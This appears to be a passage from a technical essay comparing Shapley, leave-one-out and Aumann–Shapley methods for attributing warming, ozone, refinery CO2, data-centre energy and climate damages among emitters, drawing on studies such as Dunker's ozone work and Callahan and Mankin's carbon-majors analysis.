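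Land use makes a larger difference than the choice of rule. Including CO2 from deforestation raises the share of Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay from 39 to 92 thousandths of a degree, and it moves China, India and South Africa ahead of the European Union. Ireland's share hardly changes, because most of its land-use emissions came before 1850. Wheatley added 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes of CO2 from land use instead of running these emissions through Hector. This adds the same amount to a country's share under both methods, so the percentage gap between them shrinks. For New Zealand it falls from 13.8% to 8.6%, although the absolute gap is still about 0.3 thousandths of a degree.

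### The average of the two simple shares

When the full Shapley calculation needs too much computing power, a researcher can instead average the leave-one-out share and the stand-alone share. This average equals the Shapley value when there are only two players, or when any number of players interact only in pairs, as they do if the effect is the square of the total. For 200 countries, it takes 402 runs, with two for each country, one with all countries and one with none.

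Wheatley presents the average as a likely outcome of negotiation between the Global North and the Global South. On a flattening curve, the larger emitter prefers stand-alone shares because they give it a smaller fraction of the total. In the two-emitter example, B has 57% of the summed stand-alone shares but 67% of the summed leave-one-out shares. Averaging each emitter's stand-alone and leave-one-out shares gives B 60% of the total.

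To test the approximation, Wheatley calculated exact Shapley values for 22 players, most of them single countries, using Hector's default parameters. The stand-alone shares sum to about 757 thousandths of a degree and the leave-one-out shares to about 718, compared with actual warming of 734. (The published table swaps these two totals.) The averages of the two shares sum to 737. They exceed the exact values by about 0.4% for the United States and 2.5% for Brazil. In a similar test with 20 blocs, the average is 4% too high for the Bolivarian Alliance, where methane caused 77% of the warming.

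Methane makes the average too high because its curve flattens quickly at first and then more slowly, so the midpoint between the steepest and shallowest slopes is steeper than the typical slope along the curve. By the square-root formula, the error for a small country that emits only methane is about 5%, compared with 18% for leave-one-out. Percentage errors are larger for a country whose warming and cooling nearly cancel, such as Kazakhstan, but the amounts are tiny.

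### When a share is negative

International shipping and aviation have a Shapley value of −10 thousandths of a degree, with a margin of error of 10. Ships have burned large amounts of high-sulphur fuel, and the resulting sulphate particles reflect sunlight. The climate responds slowly, so some of the cooling outlasts the particles. In the calculation with 22 players, Turkey (−6.3), Saudi Arabia (−3.7) and South Africa (−2.9) also have negative shares. In the model, their air pollution cooled the planet slightly more than their greenhouse gases warmed it.

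Climate scientists call this effect masking, because sulphur from one country can hide the warming from another country's CO2. Wheatley cites estimates that aerosols cool the planet by 0.5 to 0.8°C, and this uncertainty affects some shares much more than others. In the settings with weaker aerosol cooling, the share of China, India and South Africa rises from 111 to 132 thousandths of a degree, and that of shipping and aviation from −10 to −3. The shares of the Umbrella Group and the European Union change by only 1 thousandth. New Zealand's share goes from 2.30 to 2.32, so the results for methane emitters hardly depend on the strength of the cooling.

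Aerosols can also reverse the usual order of the methods' results. India's stand-alone share is 6.9, its Shapley value is 8.1 and its leave-one-out share is 9.7. This is probably because the cooling from particles in clouds levels off as pollution increases, so India's sulphur would have cooled more in otherwise clean air.

A negative share makes sense as a description of today's temperature, because the planet would on balance be warmer without the actor, but it is a poor basis for a payment. Sulphate particles fall out of the air within weeks, while much of the CO2 from the same ships stays for centuries, so a later evaluation date could turn the credit into a charge. Sulphur pollution also damages people's lungs, which an account that measures only temperature leaves out. And because the margin of error is as large as the share itself, it isn't certain that shipping and aviation cooled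 the planet.

One alternative is to set negative shares to zero. The remaining shares in the main calculation would then sum to 772 instead of 762, and scaling them down to 762 would give every other polluter a little of the credit for the ships' sulphur. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by removing only a country's greenhouse gases from the model. They treat aerosol cooling, about 0.4°C in 2019, as global and assign it to no country. Their shares therefore sum to the 1.22°C of warming from greenhouse gases by 2021, which is more than the warming people have experienced.

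Giving each actor two entries, one for greenhouse gases and one for aerosols, would be more informative. Shipping would have a positive figure for its CO2 and a negative one for its sulphur, and governments could decide separately whether to give any credit for the second. Computing exact Shapley values would then require treating each bloc's aerosols as a separate player, which would increase the number of players from 15 to 30 and the number of runs per setting from 32,768 to about a billion.

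### Does grouping countries change the answer?

One reviewer noted that Wheatley had not discussed how using blocs instead of countries affects the results. The published text says that 10 to 20 players are enough in practice. This can be tested with the figures in its appendix, which divides the same warming among two different sets of players. China, India and South Africa have shares of 97.2, 8.1 and −2.9 as separate players, which sum to 102.4, the same as their share as a single bloc. The European Union's share is 116.9 when most of the other players are countries and 116.8 when they are blocs, and the share for shipping and aviation is −12.1 and −12.2 respectively.

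This test is mild, since even leave-one-out is nearly right for China, India and South Africa together. A bloc that emitted only methane would be a harder test. Suppose it was responsible for 30% of all the methane added since 1850, and the rest came from many small emitters. By the square-root formula, the bloc's Shapley value is only about 1% lower than the total its members would get as many small separate players. Merging has so little effect because methane started from 42% of its present level. Merging mattered more in the earlier two-emitter example because the curve started from zero, where it is much steeper.

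Grouping countries does hide information. The total of 102.4 for the bloc that includes South Africa doesn't show that South Africa's share is negative, and the figure for Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay doesn't show Brazil's own share. Someone would still have to divide each bloc's share among its members. The totals also depend on bloc memberships that were chosen for other reasons. If Brazil were grouped with China, India and South Africa, roughly 25 thousandths of a degree would move to their bloc.

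With random sampling, an analyst can treat every country as a player. The analyst averages over a random sample of orders instead of all possible orders. One pass through an order gives a figure for every player, and the shares sum to the total no matter how few orders the analyst draws.

Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, tested this on FaIR, another simple climate model. The players were 14 causes of climate change, such as CO2, methane and volcanoes, and the effect was how far and for how long warming exceeds 2°C by 2100 in a high-emissions scenario. The exact calculation took 16,384 runs and gave a total of 141.3 degree-years. CO2 accounted for 126.8 and methane for 17.5, together more than the total because some other causes have negative shares.

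With 25 random orders, Jansma needed about 292 runs, and the largest error for any cause was typically 4.8 degree-years. Jansma also tried pairing each order with its reverse. Fifty orders paired this way took about 546 runs and cut the typical largest error to 0.5 degree-years. Pairing helps because a cause that comes early in one order comes late in the other, so the pair averages a steep part of the curve with a flat one, much as the average of leave-one-out and stand-alone shares does.

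For 200 countries, 50 orders would take at most 9,952 runs. Jansma shows that the number of orders needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of players, although each order gets longer. Sampling also works for small countries, because what a small methane emitter adds always lies between its leave-one-out and stand-alone shares. By the square-root formula, 50 unpaired orders would typically estimate its share to within about 2%.

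### An Aumann–Shapley calculation on the same model

The Aumann–Shapley rule would avoid the blocs and the random orders. Wheatley did not try it, but it would work with Hector unchanged. The analyst would keep natural causes such as volcanoes fixed, scale everyone's emissions in every year to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of their actual size, and estimate each country's marginal effect at each level by raising its emissions slightly.

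For 200 countries and five levels, this takes 1,005 runs per setting. All 256 settings would need about 257,000 runs, which the machine that took 154 hours for 15 players could finish in under five hours. Five levels are enough for methane, where the square-root formula gives an error of about 0.1%. Two levels would keep the error below 1% and take 402 runs per setting, the same number as averaging the leave-one-out and stand-alone shares. Aerosols and the carbon cycle might need more levels, and the completeness check would show whether they do.

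A bloc's share would be the sum of its members' shares, so the shares would no longer depend on which countries negotiate together. It would also become practical to list greenhouse gases and aerosols separately. The analyst would raise each country's greenhouse gases in one run and its aerosols in another, which would roughly double the number of runs, whereas exact Shapley values would require squaring that number.

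The calculation would be faster still if Hector could compute all its marginal effects in a single pass, as neural networks can. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026) shows that this is possible for a far more complex model of the ocean and sea ice. If programmers rewrote Hector in the same way, five passes per setting would be enough to calculate every country's share. The ocean model also contains switches, such as sea-ice thresholds, and a slope calculated on one side of a switch does not show what happens on the other.

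## Where the Aumann–Shapley formula is used on pollution

Air-quality researchers already use the calculation that would work for Hector. They have used it since 2015, under a different name, to divide ozone among its sources. An economist had earlier proposed using the Aumann–Shapley formula for the CO2 from an oil refinery, and engineers have used it or related formulas for power grids and computers.

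### Dividing ozone among its sources

Sunlight makes ground-level ozone from nitrogen oxides (NOx), which come mostly from burning fuel, and volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which come from solvents, fuel vapour and trees. Adding NOx produces more ozone where NOx is scarce but can suppress ozone where NOx is plentiful, so the same lorry can raise ozone in the countryside and lower it in a city centre.

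Dunker (2015), in *Path-integral method for the source apportionment of photochemical pollutants*, starts from two simulations, one with all emissions and one with natural emissions only. The difference between them is the ozone due to human activity. To divide it, Dunker multiplies the emissions of each human source $m$ by a factor $\lambda_m$, which rises from 0 to 1. If all the factors rise together, the share of source $m$ is

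$$\phi_m = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial c}{\partial \lambda_m}(\lambda, \dots, \lambda)\, d\lambda$$

where $c$ is the ozone concentration. This is the Aumann–Shapley formula, with natural emissions held fixed as the baseline. Dunker took the equation from a calculus textbook and cites no work on cost sharing. The paper compares it to a result in thermodynamics: the change in a gas's energy depends only on its initial and final states, but how that change divides into heat and work depends on the route between them.

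The decoupled direct method calculates the slopes in the formula alongside the concentrations. It uses the model's chemical equations, so the slopes include indirect effects, such as one source's NOx reacting with another's VOCs.

Dunker found that the integral needs only three or four emission levels, using a simplified model with full ozone chemistry but only two boxes of air. With so few levels, their placement matters, because the first traces of NOx have a very large effect on ozone in clean air. Dunker therefore spaced them evenly, or nearly so, in the square root of $\lambda$, which puts more of them near zero. With three levels, the model runs at about 1%, 25% and 79% of full human emissions. Integrating over the square root of $\lambda$ also fixes the calculation for the two emitters on a square-root curve. Ten equal steps in $\lambda$ gave A a share of 1.63 instead of 1.8, but after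 the substitution the integrand is constant and a single step gives exactly 1.8.

Dunker, Koo and Yarwood (2017), in *Contributions of foreign, domestic and natural emissions to US ozone*, applied the method to the whole United States for March to September 2010. The table gives some of their results in parts per billion (ppb), averaged over the ten days with the most ozone in each city. The US limit is 70 ppb.

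| City | Natural background | US emissions | Canada and Mexico | Human-made inflow from outside the modelled region | Total ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | 25.5 | 53.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 83.8 |
| Cleveland | 26.1 | 39.8 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 73.1 |
| Sacramento | 24.9 | 39.3 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 69.8 |
| Denver | 49.9 | 11.9 | 0.2 | 9.4 | 72.2 |

The entries for each city fall short of its total by less than 1 ppb, mostly because three levels only approximate the integral. Domestic rules can reduce ozone much less in Denver than in Washington. On the ten days when Denver's natural background is highest, US emissions account for only 3.4 ppb of its ozone and the inflow for 9.6 ppb.

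Some of these figures depend on what the modellers counted as inflow and as natural. American pollution that drifts out of the modelled region and back in counts as inflow. The "natural" simulation keeps methane at its present level of about 1,750 ppb, although most of that methane is human-made. Any ozone this methane produces is therefore counted as natural background and not attributed to any source.

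The usual alternative is to switch off one source at a time, which air-quality researchers call the brute-force or zero-out method. The resulting leave-one-out shares generally don't sum to the human contribution. The path-integral method produces shares that do, with a moderate increase in effort. In an earlier study by Dunker and colleagues, it took 2.7 times the effort of zero-out. The extra runs also show how ozone changes at intermediate levels of emissions.

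US emissions have small negative shares of the ozone in Cleveland, Dallas and Denver on some days, because large amounts of NOx suppress ozone. Dunker and colleagues infer that only large cuts in emissions would reduce ozone on those days. If so, a negative share is a warning to regulators that small cuts would not work, and it would be perverse to pay emitters for having one.

### Another path, another culprit

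The human sources do not all have to grow together. In the two-box model, Dunker also tried one path on which regulators cut VOCs first and NOx later, and another with the opposite order. The factors for the two pollutants followed different curves, so one pollutant had fallen by about 80% before the other had fallen by more than 20%.

| Path | Main results for ozone |
|---|---|
| All emissions cut together | Road vehicles have the largest share for most of the period, and industry ranks above fuel combustion |
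| NOx cut first | Road vehicles still have the largest share, but fuel combustion ranks above industry |
| VOCs cut first | Industry has the largest share for most of the period, and fuel combustion has a negative share throughout |

The integral runs from clean air to polluted air, the reverse of cutting emissions, so cutting VOCs first means adding NOx first. The first NOx produces a lot of ozone, but the air soon has so much NOx that adding more reduces ozone. Most of the NOx on this path therefore counts as reducing ozone. Fuel combustion (boilers and power plants) emits mostly NOx, so it gets a negative share. Industry emits the most VOCs and gets the largest share.

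A reviewer of the 2015 paper found it "very problematic" that the shares depended on the order of the calculation. Dunker answered in *Replies to Reviewer 1* that the shares depend on the order in which emissions are controlled, because the chemistry changes as emissions fall. Each path represents a strategy for cutting emissions, and once regulators have chosen a strategy, there is only one set of shares.

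That argument works for a planner but is awkward for anyone sending out bills. A power company would favour whichever strategy gave it a negative share, even if nobody carried the strategy out. In their 2017 study, Dunker and colleagues defend the straight path on the grounds that US regulators have cut the main ozone-forming pollutants by roughly similar fractions. Between 1990 and 2015, NOx fell by 54%, VOCs by 41% and carbon monoxide by 65%. This defence relies on a forecast about policy, which a change of policy could undermine. Such a change would not affect the economists' argument for the same path, which is that it follows from axioms about fair prices.

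The Shapley value averages over the paths that switch sources off one after another. No single strategy has to be chosen, but a regulator would be unlikely to follow any of these paths.

### Shares of pollution do not predict the effect of cuts

Some air-quality researchers object to using shares for planning, however carefully they are calculated. *Source apportionment and sensitivity analysis* distinguishes a source's contribution to current pollution from its impact, which is how much pollution changes when the source's emissions change. The two are equivalent when concentrations respond linearly to emissions. *Source Apportionment and Planning* (Clappier, Pernigotti and colleagues, 2017) begins with a linear case in which two sources contribute 100 units each to a total of 200, so removing either one would lower the total by 100.

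Fine particles from farming and traffic are a case where this fails. Ammonia from farms and NOx from traffic can form ammonium nitrate, which needs one molecule derived from each. Suppose a region has enough ammonia for 100 units of particles but enough NOx for only 50. If all the NOx reacts, there are 50 units to divide between farming and traffic.

| | Farms | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Share by mass of the particles | 11 | 39 |
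| Leave-one-out share | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 25 |
| Aumann–Shapley share | 0 | 50 |
| Reduction if the source halves its emissions | 0 | 25 |

Halving the farms' ammonia would not reduce the particles, because half of the ammonia was surplus. The Aumann–Shapley share of zero matches this result, while the other three methods assign the farms a positive share. But cutting the ammonia by 75% would remove half the particles, so no single number for the farms could predict the effect of both cuts.

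The practical answer is to run the model again with the proposed cut. Dunker's reviewer says planners do roughly this. They use shares to find sources worth controlling, then simulate specific measures. *Source apportionment to support air quality management practices* (2022), a guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, likewise warns that different methods can lead to different conclusions about how to manage air quality. Thunis and Pisoni (2024) ask "yes but for which purpose?" in *Role of Source Apportionment to support Air Quality management*, a set of slides from the same centre.

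Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from nonlinearity. *Geographic sources of ozone air pollution and mortality burden in Europe* rejects estimating contributions to ozone by switching sources off, and instead uses tagging to divide ozone among sources in 35 countries. In tagging, the model labels pollutants by origin and tracks them through the air. The method conserves mass, so the labelled parts sum to the total. Dunker's reviewer also favoured tagging, arguing that a negative contribution is a sign that the path-integral method measures sensitivity and not the mass a source contributed.

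But ozone contains no atom that identifies a particular car or paint factory as its source, so tagging depends on conventions. *Comparison of ozone formation attribution techniques in the northeastern United States* describes the ones in CAMx, the regional model that Dunker and colleagues also use. CAMx calculates the ratio of the rate at which the air produces hydrogen peroxide to the rate at which it produces nitric acid. It attributes new ozone to NOx if the ratio is above 0.35 and to VOCs if it is below. A small change in the air can therefore shift the attribution from one group of emitters to another. Users can choose a setting that reassigns ozone to human sources when the ingredient limiting its formation is natural.

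This dispute affects regulation more than compensation. In the example, a small cut in ammonia would do nothing, which is a good reason not to spend public money on it. But that might not excuse the farms from helping to pay for illness the particles had already caused.

### An oil refinery's CO2

A refinery makes petrol, diesel, kerosene and heavy fuel oil together, so no meter can measure the diesel's share of its CO2. Governments want that figure when they compare fuels over their whole life cycle or consider taxing them differently. *Economics and the Refinery's CO2 Emissions Allocation Problem* (Pierru, 2007) calculates it from the linear programme that refiners use to plan production.

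The programme finds the flows of crude oil and half-finished products that meet the demand for each fuel at the lowest cost, including the cost of emission permits. The flows must stay within the capacity of each processing unit, and each fuel must meet its legal quality standards. The solution gives each fuel's marginal contribution, which is the extra CO2 from producing one more tonne of it after the refinery has adjusted everything else.

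Dividing the CO2 by the mass or energy of the fuels would be simpler, and the shares would add up to the total, but a tonne of fuel that needed a lot of processing would count the same as one that needed little. Economists prefer marginal contributions for decisions. Babusiaux and Pierru (2009), in *Modelling and allocation of CO2 emissions in a multiproduct industry*, show that under some conditions these also add up to the total emissions. This holds in many long-run models, where the refiner can build whatever units it needs and doubling the demand for every fuel doubles the emissions.

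This fails when capacity is fixed. Suppose a refinery makes 50 units of petrol and 50 of diesel. A modern plant can make only 50 units of fuel in total, and emits 0.2 tonnes of CO2 per unit of petrol and 0.3 per unit of diesel. An older, more expensive plant makes the rest and emits 0.3 tonnes more per unit of either fuel. The refinery emits 40 tonnes altogether.

| | Petrol, tonnes per unit | Diesel, tonnes per unit | CO2 accounted for, tonnes |
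|---|---|---|---|
| Equal charge per unit | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.50 | 0.60 | 55 |
| Aumann–Shapley | 0.35 | 0.45 | 40 |

Any extra unit has to come from the older plant, so the marginal figures are calculated as if all 100 units had been made there. As in the shipping example, the cheaper plant can meet the first half of the growth in demand, so the Aumann–Shapley rule charges each fuel the average of its marginal contributions at the two plants.

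A real refinery has many such limits, and each time the plan changes, so do the marginal contributions. They are constant between changes, which reduces the integral to a sum:

$$s_i = \sum_{k} (\lambda_{k+1} - \lambda_k)\, e_{ik}$$

Here $e_{ik}$ is the marginal CO2 of fuel $i$ during stage $k$, in which demand grows from a fraction $\lambda_k$ to $\lambda_{k+1}$ of its actual level. The refinery chooses each plan to minimise its total cost, but the formula includes only the CO2. Pierru notes that the same stages and weights would work for dividing sulphur emissions.

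Shares that don't add up are also a problem in practice. Concawe, the European refining industry's research body, once estimated the refinery CO2 due to petrol and diesel by slightly changing the demand for each in its model. It developed a new method partly because life-cycle assessments require the figures to sum to the refineries' total emissions, and these did not.

Concawe's later *Estimating the CO2 intensities of EU refinery products* gives diesel a higher CO2 intensity than petrol and kerosene, and gives high-sulphur fuel oil a negative one. If refineries had to make less of this heavy oil, they would convert it into lighter fuels, which takes energy. Making more heavy oil therefore reduces CO2 emissions at the refinery, although burning the oil later still releases CO2.

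Pierru first tried the Aumann–Shapley rule on a simplified refinery in *Allocating the CO2 emissions of an oil refinery with Aumann-Shapley prices*. A fuel's marginal contribution can jump when demand changes slightly, and averaging it over stages gives a steadier figure. Tehrani Nejad Moghaddam (2010) published a comment under the same title on the method's conceptual and technical difficulties. One obvious difficulty is that the calculation needs the refinery's plan at a few per cent of normal output, where many real units could not run. Pierru (2010) replied, defending the prices as an attempt to recreate long-run marginal costs in a model where capacity cannot adjust.

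By 2007 Pierru already preferred a different rule, Ramsey pricing, for a tax on fuel imported from countries where refiners ignore their CO2. Ramsey pricing gives the rate that distorts demand least. In France, Pierru expected it to adjust the burden on diesel proportionally more than the burden on petrol.

### Power grids and data centres

Electricity users share power stations much as fuels share a refinery. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) lists the Aumann–Shapley rule among the existing ways to divide a grid's carbon emissions. Its own method uses deep learning to estimate Shapley values for thousands of participants, where earlier work handled dozens. The estimates take less than five minutes, the interval at which operators update the grid.

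The paper judges the fairness of the other methods against the Shapley value, which makes any difference between an Aumann–Shapley share and a Shapley value an error. But the two rules differ by design, since only the Aumann–Shapley share is sure to stay the same if a factory registers its workshops as separate customers.

Data centres raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since many customers' programs run on the same machines. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) surveys ways to divide the power use and carbon emissions among those programs. Some methods measure each program's energy use, and another uses the Shapley value to divide a cloud data centre's emissions among its workloads.

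*FaasMeter* (2024) explains why the exact Shapley value is hard to calculate in serverless computing, where customers upload small programs called functions and the provider runs them on shared servers. The exact calculation requires the energy use of every combination of functions. The provider can observe only the combinations that happen to run, whereas a climate researcher can simulate a world without Ireland's emissions. *FaasMeter* therefore estimates each function's footprint with a method meant to preserve the properties that define the Shapley value, including completeness.

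A server also uses power while it is idle, and *FaasMeter* divides this power equally among the functions, as the Shapley value would. Suppose the idle power is 120 watts and three customers have one function each, so each customer is assigned 40 watts. If one customer splits its function in two, each of the four functions is assigned 30 watts, and that customer's total rises to 60 watts although the server does the same work. This would give customers a reason to bundle their code into fewer, larger functions. The fixed-cost rule of Mirman, Samet and Tauman would avoid this by dividing idle power in proportion to the power each function adds when it runs.

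### Who chose the path and the baseline

| Case | Path | Baseline | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ozone (Dunker and colleagues) | All human emissions grow together | Natural emissions, with present-day methane | To find how much of the ozone comes from US emissions |
| Refinery CO2 (Pierru) | Demand for all fuels grows together | No production, but with existing capacity | Life-cycle assessment and a possible import tax |
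| Serverless computing (*FaasMeter*) | None, because it approximates the Shapley value | A server using no power at all | To show customers their programs' footprints |

In all three cases, researchers made these choices without needing the agreement of anyone who would receive a share. Nobody paid according to the ozone results or Pierru's refinery calculation. Cornell's telephone users did pay Aumann–Shapley prices, but they belonged to one university that could impose them. The pollution studies are good evidence that the calculation is practical, but whether polluters would agree to pay according to the results is only weakly supported.

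Polluters would have grounds to dispute the 2017 ozone study's funding and its choice of baseline. The Coordinating Research Council paid for the study, and its backers include American oil and car companies, which have an interest in how much ozone regulators attribute to domestic sources. The study used natural background as the baseline, but an earlier study by the same three researchers used US background, which removes only American emissions. With that baseline, foreign pollution gets no share of Denver's ozone. If the United States is then treated as a single actor, its Aumann–Shapley share equals its leave-one-out share, because only its emissions increase along the path.

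## From shares of warming to shares of damage

To turn a polluter's share of warming into a share of damage, researchers add two models to the chain. One estimates how much each region warms as the planet does, and the other how much income or how many lives the region loses to the extra heat. Damage often accelerates as the world warms, so leave-one-out shares can be too high, whereas they were too low for methane's warming. Damage also harms particular people, who may want compensation.

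### The same tonnage at different times

Callahan and Mankin (2025) argue in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* that the damage a company caused depends on how much it emitted, when it emitted, and which type of damage is considered.

A small example shows how much they can matter. Suppose the world's cumulative emissions have caused 100 units of damage, and one company emitted 5% of the total. Its proportional share is 5 units. The differential method, which follows the historical order of emissions, gives

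$$\phi = \int_0^1 p(s)\,D'(s)\,ds$$

where $s$ is the fraction of the world's emissions that has already occurred, $p(s)$ is the company's part of the emissions at that stage, and $D(s)$ is the damage so far. The table compares five histories with the same tonnage. In the last three, the company emits everything during one fifth of the world's emissions, when it accounts for a quarter of them.

| Company's emissions | Damage proportional to emissions | Accelerating damage ($100s^2$) | S-shaped damage ($100(3s^2-2s^3)$) |
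|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% of the world's | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rising steadily from 0% to 10% | 5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| All in the first fifth | 5 | 1 | 2.6 |
| All in the middle fifth | 5 | 5 | 7.4 |
| All in the last fifth | 5 | 9 | 2.6 |

If damage accelerates, a late emitter is charged nine times as much as an early one for the same tonnage. This would suit old Western oil companies better than Saudi Aramco and Gazprom, whose emissions grew rapidly only in recent decades. The S-shaped curve fits damage that levels off once little is left to destroy, such as the loss of coral reefs. On that curve, companies that emitted during the steep middle stretch get the largest shares.

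The Aumann–Shapley share is 5 in every cell, because damage in this example depends only on the total emitted. The leave-one-out share doesn't depend on the company's history either, but it varies greatly with the curve. It is 9.75 if damage accelerates but only about 0.7 if the damage curve is S-shaped, because nearly all the reefs would then have died even without this company's emissions. Twenty such companies would together be assigned 195 units of damage on the first curve and 14.5 on the second, although the actual damage is 100 on both.

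### Oil companies and extreme heat

Callahan and Mankin applied the leave-one-out method to the CO2 and methane of 111 producers in the Carbon Majors database. Their calculation has three steps:

1. They ran the simple climate model FaIR with all the world's emissions and again without one company's. They repeated this for more than 1,000 settings of the model. Chevron accounts for about 0.025°C of the warming in 2020.
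2. They converted global warming into regional changes in the temperature of the five hottest days of the year. This step, called pattern scaling, multiplies global warming by a coefficient for each region, which they estimated from 80 simulations with full climate models.
3. They converted the hotter days into lost income, using a statistical relationship between extreme heat and economic growth. Tropical regions lose more than 1 percentage point of growth for each extra degree on the hottest days, while temperate regions are much less affected.

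The company's share of the damage is the difference between the economy with and without its emissions. The table gives losses from 1991 to 2020, in trillions of 2020 US dollars.

| | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |
| All 111 companies | 28 | 12–49 |

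The reason for using leave-one-out is legal. Courts often ask whether the plaintiff would have been harmed but for the defendant's actions, and a simulation without Chevron's emissions addresses that question directly, assuming that nobody else would have sold the oil instead. That test was designed to decide whether a defendant caused an injury, so the same comparison doesn't necessarily divide the damages correctly when a hundred defendants caused the injury together.

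In this case the shares probably come close to adding up. Callahan and Mankin repeated the calculation for hypothetical emitters of different sizes and found that losses rise almost linearly with emissions. Each additional percentage point of the world's CO2 and methane emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion in losses. They object to dividing damage in proportion to emissions partly because of nonlinearity, but by their own estimate it makes little difference to global losses from heat.

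Some of that linearity comes from the models. Warming from CO2 is nearly proportional to cumulative emissions, and pattern scaling is linear by construction, so the economic step is the main place where nonlinearity could enter. A study of floods or dying reefs might get a different result. The start date still matters. For an emitter of 5% of the world's total, counting from 1990 instead of 1850 lowers the losses from $4.2 trillion to $2.5 trillion.

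The dollar figures are much less certain than the companies' relative shares. Chevron's high damage estimate is 4.5 times its low one, but its share of the total for all 111 companies is 6.6% using the low estimates, 7.1% using the central ones and 7.3% using the high ones. The shares vary less because the same damage function applies to every company, so an error in it shifts all the estimates together and mostly cancels out when they are divided. A fund that has already fixed its total needs only the shares, but a court that has to set damages in dollars must use the less certain figures.

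Results for single events are weaker still. Chevron's share of the losses from the 2012 heatwave in the United States is $28.8 billion, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the 2010 heatwave in Russia, the range is from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion, so it isn't clear that Chevron's emissions did any economic harm there.

Callahan and Mankin leave out sea-level rise, floods and other hazards, which would raise their damage estimate. They also leave out the benefits of the fuel, arguing that customers have already paid the companies for those. This second omission seems right for a causal account of damage, though they accept that courts may weigh benefits against damage.

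### The price of a past tonne

Economists usually measure climate damage per tonne. The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the future damage from emitting one more tonne of CO2 today. Burke and colleagues extend it to tonnes that are already in the air. For a tonne emitted in year $t_e$, the damage is

$$D(t_e) = \sum_{t \ge t_e} (1+r)^{\,t_s-t}\,\Delta Y_t$$

where $\Delta Y_t$ is the income the world loses in year $t$ because of that tonne, $t_s$ is the year in which the emitter pays, and $r$ is the discount rate. The sum includes harm that has already happened and harm still to come. With payment in 2020 and a rate of 2%, $100 of damage from 1990 counts as $181 and $100 of damage expected in 2050 counts as $55. At 5%, they count as $432 and $23.

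The future damage from past emissions is much larger than the damage so far, because CO2 stays in the air for centuries and later warming acts on a world that is already hotter. Even if a country stopped emitting tomorrow, most of the damage from its emissions would still be to come.

*$10 Trillion in Carbon Cost?*, an article on a carbon-market website, reports an estimate that US emissions since 1990 caused $10.2 trillion of damage by 2020. About 30% of that damage fell on the United States, about $500 billion on India and about $330 billion on Brazil. Each entry in an account of damage must therefore identify both the emitter and the victim, and most countries appear as both. Science Focus' *The US is now paying more than any other country* reports that the UK caused $1.1 trillion of damage and suffered $880 billion.

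These figures rose steeply while the study was in preparation. The table compares the published figures with those in an earlier working paper, Burke, Zahid and colleagues' *Quantifying Climate Change Loss and Damage Consistent with a Social Cost*. The published figure for flights comes from a press release on Nature Asia.

| | Working paper | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Damage by 2020 from US emissions since 1990 | $2 trillion | $10.2 trillion |
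| Part of it in India | $293 billion | $500 billion |
| Part of it in Brazil | $167 billion | $330 billion |
| Damage by 2100 from one long-haul flight a year for a decade | $5,500 | $25,000 |

Most of the increase probably comes from a single change to the economic model. In the first draft that the journal's referees saw, a hot year affected growth only in that year, while in the second it also affected growth in the next five years. The peer review file for Burke and colleagues' paper shows that, for a tonne emitted in 1990, this change raised estimated past damage from $4 to $180 and estimated future damage from $327 to about $2,000.

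The underlying dispute is whether economies recover from heat. Suppose a hot year lowers a country's output by 1%. If output is back on its old path after three years, the total loss is at most about 3% of one year's output. If it never recovers, the country loses 1% every year, which adds up to 80% of a year's output over 80 years even without economic growth. Callahan and Mankin assume that economies recover from extreme heat after two or three years. Burke and colleagues assume in their main estimates that losses from higher average temperatures are permanent, because they find losses persist for at least 10 to 15 years.

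A referee objected that such data can't show what happens after that, and that permanent effects on growth would eventually shrink some hot countries' economies to nothing. In response, Burke and colleagues added scenarios in which output recovers over the following 5 to 20 years, and the estimated damage is lower in these scenarios. Another referee asked whether a court could use one draft's estimate of the future damage from Saudi Aramco's emissions, which ranged from $16 trillion to $194 trillion.

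The new model also changed the victims' shares of the damage. India's share of the damage from US emissions fell from about 15% in the working paper to about 5% in the published version, although the dollar amount rose. The share probably fell because the new model shows losses in cooler, richer countries too. A percentage point of lost output is worth far more dollars in the United States than in Mali, so an account in dollars can make the richest country look like the main victim. One referee asked for a discussion of what this would mean for the small island states that had campaigned for compensation since the 1990s.

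### A referee's case for averaging

The first referee of Burke and colleagues' paper also raised the problem of non-additivity. Burke and colleagues calculated each country's damage with all other countries' emissions held fixed, which treats every country's tonnes as if they were the last emitted. If damage accelerates as emissions rise, the last tonne does more harm than the average one. The referee wrote that the true damage "is given by integrating under a marginal cost curve" and warned that the paper's method could vastly overstate the total.

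The Aumann–Shapley rule integrates the marginal damage from the first tonne to the last, although neither the referee nor the authors mention the rule in this exchange. They were discussing the total damage, which the rule would also divide among the emitters.

Burke and colleagues replied that they had removed each country's whole emissions history from the model, rather than multiplying a marginal price by its tonnage. This answers only part of the objection, because leave-one-out shares can add up to more than the total damage even when each is calculated exactly. Burke and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they varied the size of a burst of emissions in 1990 from a thousand tonnes to 100 billion tonnes, and the damage per tonne changed by only a few per cent. In the second, they recalculated the damage from US emissions on the assumption that all countries had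 cut theirs by 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. The US figure fell, as the referee's argument implies, but again by only a few per cent.

The referee was satisfied with these tests, the second of which comes close to an Aumann–Shapley calculation. If the damage per tonne hardly changes even when everyone emits 70% less, its average over all levels of emissions can't be far from the leave-one-out figure.

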